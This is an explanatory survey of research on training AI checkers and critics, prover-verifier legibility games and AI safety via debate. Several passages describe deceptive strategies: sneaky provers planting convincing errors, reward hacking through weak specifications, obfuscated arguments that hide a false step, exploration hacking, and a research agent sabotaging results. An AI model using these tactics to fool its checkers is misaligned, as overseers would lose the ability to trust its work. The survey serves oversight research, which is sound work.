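A test can settle an objection to a program, but it can't settle whether a proof written in ordinary language leaves out a necessary step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker for such proofs. Mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The checker listed the faults it found and gave its own score. If the mathematicians' score was s and the checker's was s′, the checker earned

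R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its answer followed the required format.

This reward ignores the list of faults. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes its own conclusion. A checker that gives it 0 for an arithmetic error that isn't there still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to score whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the first checker's score. It learned from mathematicians' ratings of earlier reviews. The new reward was

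R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the answer follows the format and R_meta is the second checker's score. Because the terms multiply, a review with invented faults earns nothing even if its score for the proof is right.

The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The second checker supplied both the quality ratings and the training reward, so part of the rise could come from reviews that exploit its errors.

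Shao and colleagues then used the first checker to train a generator, which wrote a proof followed by a review of its own work. Without this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the checker could easily find flaws. Its reward was

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-review,

with the self-review scored by R_score × R_meta. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.24, and if it writes a correct proof and reviews it accurately, it earns 1. Admitting a fault therefore pays something, but repairing it pays more.

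As the generator improved, labelling its proofs by hand became slow. The researchers began running the checker many times on each proof and having the second checker confirm or reject the faults it reported. If enough reviews giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no review found a genuine fault, it received 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the mathematicians' judgments, but a fault that every review missed would still have produced a label of 1 and trained the next checker to accept it.

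The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the proofs. For each problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, reviewed each proof 64 times and revised the pool for up to 16 rounds, so the results don't show how much the second checker contributed.

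Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that contribution more directly in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained one checker on its verdicts alone and another on its verdicts and reasons, then made three further changes to the second. The table gives the results on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
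| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Also trained on more difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Also trained on repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Also required eight reviews to agree before accepting | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the checker for its reasons helped it reject invalid proofs, though with so few proofs the difference was only a handful of cases. The mix of training data mattered more. Most of the difficult proofs added to the training data were wrong, and the checker became too strict. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs corrected this.

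Another model scored the reasons by comparing them with a mathematician's written analysis of the same proof. This is easier than judging them from the proof alone, which the second checker in *DeepSeekMath-V2* had to do, but it required about 2,000 expert annotations.

Kong and colleagues also tested existing models on 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. It gave adequate reasons for rejecting only 55.1% of the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error.

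Another way to judge a critique is to have a model act on it. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a model revises an answer several times using the same critique, and the critique's reward depends on how many revisions are right. This improved the critiques and answers of a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. But a good revision doesn't prove the critique was right, because the model may have fixed the answer on its own. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards a critique only if the weakness is real, the generator follows the advice and that aspect of the work improves. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains critics of web pages, rewards accurate diagnosis first and adds a reward for helpfulness later.

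A checker's reasons are easier to score when they take a precise form. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a checker for AI-generated images, got better results when the checker drew a box around each fault than when it explained the fault in words.

### What tests and proof checkers can settle

Developers can train a critic on test results and then use it where no tests exist. *SWE-Critix* (2026) rewards a critic for correctly predicting, from the record of a coding agent's work, whether the code passes its tests. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also trains its critic to name the type of failure, such as a timeout, and to score passing programs well above failing ones. Without the required gap in scores, a critic can end up giving every program nearly the same score.

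*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for mathematics with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A model wrote each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in Lean, without seeing Lean's response. If every step passed, the proof counted as correct. Otherwise, the first step that failed and all later ones counted as incorrect. A second model then removed cases where only the Lean code was wrong. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotators.

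The researchers used these labels to train checkers that read only the ordinary-language version. For a faulty proof, the reward was

0.7 × (share of correct steps labelled correct) × (share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right.

If a ten-step proof first goes wrong at step 7, a checker scores 0 for labeling every step correct, 0.3 for labeling every step incorrect, and 0.65 for placing the first error at step 9. But approving a correct proof in full scores 1, and about 60% of the proofs were correct, so a checker that approved everything would still average about 0.6.

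A small Qwen model trained this way labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on human labels of short mathematics solutions reached 60.3%. This test favoured the Lean-trained checker because the proofs came from the same process as its training data. On four outside benchmarks, the Lean-trained checker scored higher than the other on three and lower on the fourth, by 74.9 to 83.0.

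Lean's acceptances were more reliable labels than its rejections. A step can fail in Lean because the model translated it badly, and only another model had checked the translation against the original. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that usually came from the formal code. In the two largest remaining categories, Claude still judged 13 of 30 sampled steps sound.

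A proof checker also cannot determine whether a specification, the formal statement of what a program should do, matches what the customer wanted. Suppose the specification for the booking function requires only that it never accept a request that overlaps an existing meeting. A function that rejects every request meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a form of reward hacking in which a model writes a specification so weak that it is easy to satisfy.

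A specification can also be wrong. If it forbids a meeting from starting at the moment another ends, a proof checker will certify a function that refuses back-to-back meetings. A reference solution can contain the same mistake. A critic that correctly expects back-to-back meetings to be accepted will then write a test whose expected output differs from the reference's. The test counts as invalid and earns no reward, so the critic learns not to raise an objection the customer would want to hear.

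Developers can catch some weak specifications by writing deliberately wrong functions, such as one that rejects every request, and checking that the specification rules them out. Someone must still decide from the customer's instructions which functions are wrong. A critic can compare the specification with those instructions, but no test or proof checker can determine whether its objection is right, so its reward again depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

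## Training generators to write solutions a weaker model can check

Developers can also make checking easier by changing how the generator writes. Suppose two booking functions are correct, but one handles each case in turn and the other uses nested conditions that are hard to follow. A weak checker may be able to confirm only the first. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls work *legible* if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any error.

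A generator can learn to exploit a fixed checker, so the main methods for improving legibility also train the checker on mistakes designed to fool it.

### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which a generator, the *prover*, presents arguments to a weaker checker, the *verifier*. The checker earns reward for correctly answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a booking function is correct. The prover earns reward for getting the checker to answer yes, even when the right answer is no. The prover therefore gains from giving good evidence for correct functions and misleading evidence for incorrect ones, and the checker has to learn which arguments to trust.

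A checker is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is no. An incomplete checker will reject some correct functions however good the argument for them, and a prover can get an unsound checker to accept incorrect ones.

Whether the game leads to a complete and sound checker depends on which side commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that when the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing. Any difference between its arguments for right and wrong functions would help the checker catch the wrong ones, and under the game's scoring the prover loses more from a confident "no" than it gains from a confident "yes". If both sides choose at once, the game can settle into a state where the checker ignores every argument and the prover has no incentive to improve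 them.

If the checker commits to a strategy before the prover does, and before seeing the specific problem, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the checker is complete and sound. The prover then has to meet the checker's standard of evidence. Similarly, the generator in the inspection game worked carefully once the checker had committed to a fixed inspection rate.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on small images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The checker had to decide whether the plus was blue but could view only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. When there was no blue plus, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the checker rejected it.

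A checker can also be accurate in training because it has learned to recognise an accidental quirk in the prover's messages. To rule this out, the researchers froze the checker and kept optimising the prover against it. The checker still rejected nearly all false claims, whereas another checker, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted all of them.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues, working at OpenAI, applied the game to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. The prover and checker both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the checker had used about a thousandth of the prover's computation in its initial training. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to an existing collection, then used half of the problems to train the prover and the other half to train the checker. Each round went as follows:

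1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They train a fresh checker to give the right solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
3. They train a fresh prover, whose prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. The *helpful prover* earns its reward for solutions that are right and convincing, and the *sneaky prover* for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
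4. They add the new solutions to the next checker's training data, so that a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

If V is the checker's score, the checker's training mainly maximises the average of

log σ(V(right solution) − V(wrong solution)),

where σ converts the difference into a probability that the first solution is the right one. A difference of 2, for example, corresponds to 88%.

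The prover's reward uses V′, which is V minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, counting the current one:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a score above average | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with a score above average | −V′ | V′ |
| Any solution with a score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

For a wrong solution that scores 0.6 above average, the sneaky prover therefore gains 0.6 and the helpful prover loses 0.6. The helpful prover loses more, 1, for a correct solution that fails to convince the checker. This reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct, contrary to the theory behind the game.

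Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which was V when the solution suited the prover's role and −2 when it didn't. It worked less well. The two provers quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the checker learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. With the first reward, a very small model could tell the provers apart almost perfectly at the end of round one but hardly at all by the last round.

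The sneaky prover in effect plants errors and adapts them to the checker. Half of the checker's training examples are wrong, so it can't do well by approving everything, and because one model plays both prover roles, its wrong solutions come to resemble its honest ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did all the arithmetic correctly, and got 75 instead of 45 for the father's age.

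When Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to attack the checkers, each new round's checker generally took longer to exploit. After the first round, checkers with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted every attack for as long as it lasted, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable for several rounds. These results cover only three kinds of attack, so they fall well short of showing that the checkers are sound against every possible prover. The checkers also gave only scores, without written reasoning to show how they reached them.

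The method failed when the checker was too weak or too strong. When the checker had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. A checker as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover similar to the checker can more easily predict the checker's mistakes.

### The legibility tax

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. As the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were usually right. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised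 ones.

After training in the game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model, and people could judge its solutions as well as the starting model's. Nobody had trained it on human judgments of clarity, so what it learned from a small model carried over to people. People caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results.

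The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Current models solve such problems easily, so these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost today by training for legibility.

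Being checked therefore made the prover's work clearer, but there is no sign that it made its answers correct more often than training on the answers alone would have. When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded only the checker's score, the prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions, a case of reward hacking. Retraining the checker on those solutions generally delayed this, but the pilot found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the work.

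### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a *solver* only for correct answers, then left it unchanged while a *translator* rewrote its solutions so that a weaker checker could follow them.

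The translator also has two roles. The *faithful translator* must keep the solver's final answer, and the *sneaky translator* must argue for a wrong one. The researchers tell the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid it. Here v′ is the checker's score compared with the scores of other translations of the same solution:

| Translation | Faithful translator | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|
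| Breaks its role | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps its role, with a score at or below average | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps its role, with a score above average | v′ if the solver is right, −v′ if it is wrong | v′ |

When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator is penalised least if it keeps the wrong answer and makes it only slightly more convincing than average. The reward therefore discourages the translator from defending the solver's mistakes persuasively, but also stops it from correcting them.

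Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as checker. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The difference may overstate the benefit of separating solving from translating, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its lower accuracy.

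The translations became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily. They used only two small, old models and two rounds of training, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a solver whose reasoning is much harder to follow.

"Faithful" here means only that the final answers match, which they did in 99.8% of test cases. If the solver reached 45 through two mistakes that cancelled out, a translator could replace them with a correct derivation and still count as faithful. Someone who only wants to know whether 45 is right can check the new derivation, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the solver works, for example to decide whether to trust it on the next problem or to find out whether it exploited a flaw in a test. Researchers could measure this risk by changing a step in the solver's reasoning but not its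 answer, and seeing whether the translation changes.

A translator does have one safety advantage. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, developers don't have to train the solver's reasoning this way, and they can inspect it directly if they can still read it.

### Tests beyond school mathematics

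Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tried several versions of the game on programming problems. They took two human-written programs for each problem and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. GPT-4o, the prover, then argued about each program to GPT-4o-mini, the checker. The researchers trained both models for eight rounds. In the best versions, the checker could question the prover over several messages, and its accuracy was about 11% higher than that of a checker trained alone.

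The size of that gain depended on the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes replaced the checker's guesses in the training data with the correct verdicts, the checker trained alone became much more accurate too. The provers never wrote the programs, so the experiment shows that a prover can help a checker judge code, but it didn't test whether training makes a generator write better or clearer code.

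The checker's knowledge limits how well the game works on difficult science questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used models without training them for the game, and got its strong results in chemistry and physics, where the checker knew enough to keep challenging the prover. Near the limit of its competence, a checker may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones, and clearer writing does not help when the checker has no way to confirm the facts behind an argument.

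Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar limit in 12 models not trained to be legible to weaker ones. They gave weak models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate (81%) but ranked 11th in how much it helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy, so a fairly accurate model can still write reasoning that weaker models can use.

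Roytburg and colleagues found that, in mathematics, weak checkers were better at finding wrong solutions from models whose reasoning had helped weaker models more. On naturally occurring errors, the checkers' F1 score was 0.80 for solutions from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 for those from GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They also found that three existing reward models barely rewarded reasoning that helped weaker models, so training on those rewards is unlikely to improve such reasoning.

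*Beyond Correctness* (2026) cuts off the generator's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, has another model continue it, and gives the generator extra reward if that model reaches the right answer. The method doesn't include a sneaky prover, and reasoning that is easy to continue isn't necessarily easy to check.

### Why these methods still need correct answers

A solution that is easy to check is of little use unless it is also correct. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. The paper describes how the generator can collapse into writing empty or obviously wrong solutions because these are the easiest to judge. To prevent this, it trains the judging only on pairs that include at least one correct solution.

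Training with a checker's feedback can improve the work a generator later does alone, if the reward comes from ground truth. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator answers, reads a frozen checker's feedback and revises, and its reward depends on whether the final answer is right. This training raised the accuracy of its first attempts, made without the checker, by roughly 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary training on correct answers had stopped helping. This result is better evidence that review can teach a generator to do better work than the prover-verifier experiments are, but the checker's approval played no part in the reward.

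Kirchner and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, use correct answers to train the checker and to decide whether each solution suits the prover's or translator's role. Without them, a right solution could be mislabelled as wrong. The sneaky prover could then earn a reward for it, and the checker would learn to reject it. Formal proofs don't need an answer to each problem, but they do need a trustworthy specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewards a generator for the share of a program's proof requirements that it satisfies, and checks that the generator hasn't altered the specification to make them easier.

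Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on labelled problems will carry over to work with neither known answers nor a specification, but they trained on a single set of problems and did not test this. A developer could test it by training a generator on programs with hidden tests, then asking experts to find the errors in research reports written by the same generator.

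## What the theory of debate promises and assumes

Clearer writing still leaves the checker to follow the generator's whole solution. Debate adds a critic that directs the checker, here called the judge, to the point in dispute, so the judge has to check only that point. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, but the two models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

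### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a generator adds up eight invoices and reports a total of $320. The true total is $310, but the generator counted the sixth invoice as $30 when it is for $20. The judge has time to add two numbers and read one invoice, but not to add up all eight. The critic asks for the total of each half, picks the half that contains the error, and repeats this until one invoice is left.

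| Round | Generator's claim | Generator's halves | True halves | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–8 total $320 | $155 + $165 | $155 + $155 | Invoices 5–8 |
| 2 | Invoices 5–8 total $165 | $85 + $80 | $75 + $80 | Invoices 5–6 |
| 3 | Invoices 5–6 total $85 | $55 + $30 | $55 + $20 | Invoice 6 |

The judge reads invoice 6, sees $20 and rules against the generator. Changing the figures along the way wouldn't have helped the generator, because the two halves have to add up to the total it has already claimed, and if that total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The debate also stays short as the number of invoices grows, taking 10 rounds for 1,024 invoices and 20 for about a million.

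Irving and colleagues used the same method to settle how many primes are below a very large number. The judge does one addition or subtraction per round and, at the end, tests whether a single number is prime.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that code review could work similarly. In their example, the critic objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The generator traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes one step that uses outside code. The argument then depends on which version of that code the company runs, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

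In all these cases, the critic has to know where the error is. With the invoices, it can find out by adding up each half itself.

### The PSPACE result

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. *P* contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. *NP* contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *PSPACE* contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. Counting primes belongs to PSPACE because a computer can test the numbers one at a time and has to remember only the count so far.

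A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If a generator submits a solution for the judge to check, the two can handle NP. If a critic can then reply, the generator wins when

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still accepts.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, which lets debate settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues showed that debates with a polynomial number of statements can settle any problem in PSPACE. For each one, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer.

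*Optimal play* means that each side always makes the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find. To count primes this way, the critic would need to know exactly how many there are in each range. The judge must also be right about the one step it checks. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows why the generator must not be able to change its claim. Two search programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and the judge saw only the six pixels they revealed. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the opponent could win with any wrong digit.

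### When neither side can find the false step

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which people played the debaters and the judge, often arguing about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

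Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A fast test shows that the number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest generator claims that the number has none, and splits this into the claims that no prime factor is below some number X and that none is above it. At least one of these is false, but the critic can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

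If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a critic that picks a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and the generator wins, so training would reinforce the false conclusion nearly every time.

The critic could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could make the same complaint about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could handle the RSA example, because the honest side might explain why finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test. The false physics arguments had no similar feature to expose them. Honest arguments about the same physics problems were also long. Two had around 30 steps when less than half of each had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step for the honest side to win.

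A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a subclaim that would support its answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It then argues for that subclaim in the same way, many times over. By the end, it either is defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support a false answer. A generator could learn to do this by trial and error, just as it can learn other ways to win approval.

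Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computation, people can essentially trust only the conclusions it could verify with that computation. These conclusions cover far less than PSPACE.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the generator write out every step before the critic replies. The critic goes through the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the invoices, the generator would write down the running total after each invoice, and the critic would point to the first wrong total.

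An honest debater needs little more computation than the argument itself, roughly T log T for an argument of T steps. It wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol is called *doubly efficient* because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation.

People often disagree about individual steps, so in another version of the protocol the generator states the probability that a person would agree with each step. Suppose it reviews the research on caffeine and learning, leaves out one study as badly designed, and gives a 75% probability that a person would agree with that decision. If the critic disputes the figure, the judge asks a sample of people, and the generator wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The sample has to be larger when the final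 conclusion is more sensitive to small changes in these probabilities, and for the most sensitive conclusions the protocol saves no human effort.

The main drawback is that the generator has to write everything down. In code review, it would have to document why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method also covers only arguments that a person could check by reading them in full, and it assumes that both models can predict human judgments very accurately.

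### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues went back to splitting claims in their 2025 paper, but no longer required the critic to find the false one. In *prover-estimator debate*, the generator is the prover and the critic is the estimator:

1. The generator answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
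2. The generator splits the claim under discussion into a few subclaims.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. The generator picks the subclaim to discuss next and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide.

In each round, the generator's reward depends on whether the critic's probabilities are consistent:

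reward = weight × direction × (probability implied by the subclaims − earlier probability).

The direction is 1 if the generator said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". Suppose the critic gave a claim a probability of 70%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. A generator that said "too low" earns 0.2 times the weight on average, and one that said "too high" loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the implied probability. The critic's reward is the negative of the generator's, so the critic does best by giving probabilities that the generator can't improve on.

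Suppose the generator splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can identify it. The critic can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The generator will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If it hides an error among ten subclaims again, the critic will be off by at most one point. Obfuscation therefore earns the generator very little. The generator also receives a small reward at the start when its answer matches a yes or no drawn at random using the critic's first probability. Averaged over many questions, this reward rises with the share the generator answers correctly.

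A dishonest critic can use the same trick against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, it can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is again off by only ten percentage points, so an honest generator gains little by showing that any one of them is wrong.

The guarantee for honest generators therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

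Suppose the generator's answer is that most of 99 published studies support a drug. If it counts 66 supporting studies, it must be wrong about at least 17 of them before the majority changes, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If it counts only 50, a single mistake reverses the conclusion and ρ is 50. When every step has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps.

A generator that can't find a stable argument loses even when its answer is right, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't help false claims win. For code, the generator could offer many overlapping tests so the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Mathematical proofs are harder to make stable because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future system might use Lean to check mathematical claims and debate to check claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

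The generator must also know the right answer to every subclaim, and the guarantee against false claims holds only on average across questions. The proof shows that for any given generator, a critic with comparable computing power could match it. But the procedure for constructing this critic needs the right answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar critic. Each claim must also be split into only a few subclaims, because each extra one multiplies the paper's estimate of the critic's size by about eight. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

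### Picking the next claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. The generator splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the critic shows this and the generator loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from how the conclusion depends on each one. The debate continues with that subclaim, and the judge checks the last one.

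The critic needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Suppose the generator falsely claims a majority, saying that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so a critic that picks one at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the generator says that only 50 studies support the drug, it loses immediately because its claim is too sensitive to a single error.

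A debate with d levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so 300 separate debates would catch the claim more than 99% of the time. If each split produces 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the lowest level would mean checking 970,299 claims.

This guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the critic's strategy has to suit the generator it faces, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training less stable. Random picks also help when one model plays both roles, because the judge can still see a mistaken belief that both sides share.

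The new protocol doesn't extend debate to less stable arguments. In the invoice example, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2. With 1,024 invoices and ten rounds, the critic has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single error, no better than if it read one invoice at random. A critic that adds up the halves itself will find the error in one debate, but it has to read every invoice to do so.

Li and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, with access to people's verdicts but not to how they reach them. To catch errors reliably, the critic and judge together need a number of verdicts proportional to ρᵈ.

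*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the critic and has a single model prove its answer to the judge. Its guarantees still depend on strong assumptions about the problem. Either the result would survive errors in a small share of the human judgments, or those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### What a real system would have to satisfy

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, after which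 the company resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the models close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share below a set limit.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines.

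Even the best theorem describes only what the models would do at equilibrium, which training may never reach. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle. Both models would learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer met any, and one would then win for a while by lying again. The inspection game has a similar problem, since a checker loses its incentive to inspect when faults become rare. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

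Reinforcement learning also can't reward a strategy the model never tries. A critic that never raises a certain kind of objection won't learn that the objection would win. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze the generator and keep training the critic against it. If the generator's reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that it had not been holding back.

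The judge's mistakes matter too, especially if they follow a pattern. A developer can reduce random mistakes by asking more people and taking a majority vote. But if most of those people believe that back-to-back meetings clash, the vote will be wrong whenever a debate ends on that point. The debaters can also influence where a debate ends, so a judge who is wrong about only 1% of claims could decide far more than 1% of debates wrongly if the generator learns to steer debates towards those claims.

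Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, finding out who judges well, and identifying questions that people can't judge reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a limited set of claims. They add that in practice, a model trained to imitate human judgments would often replace the judge and have its own flaws. Buhl and colleagues restrict their agent to research questions without value judgments, where they expect people's mistakes to be less systematic, but they still have to assume that the human input is good enough.

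### An attempt to train the players

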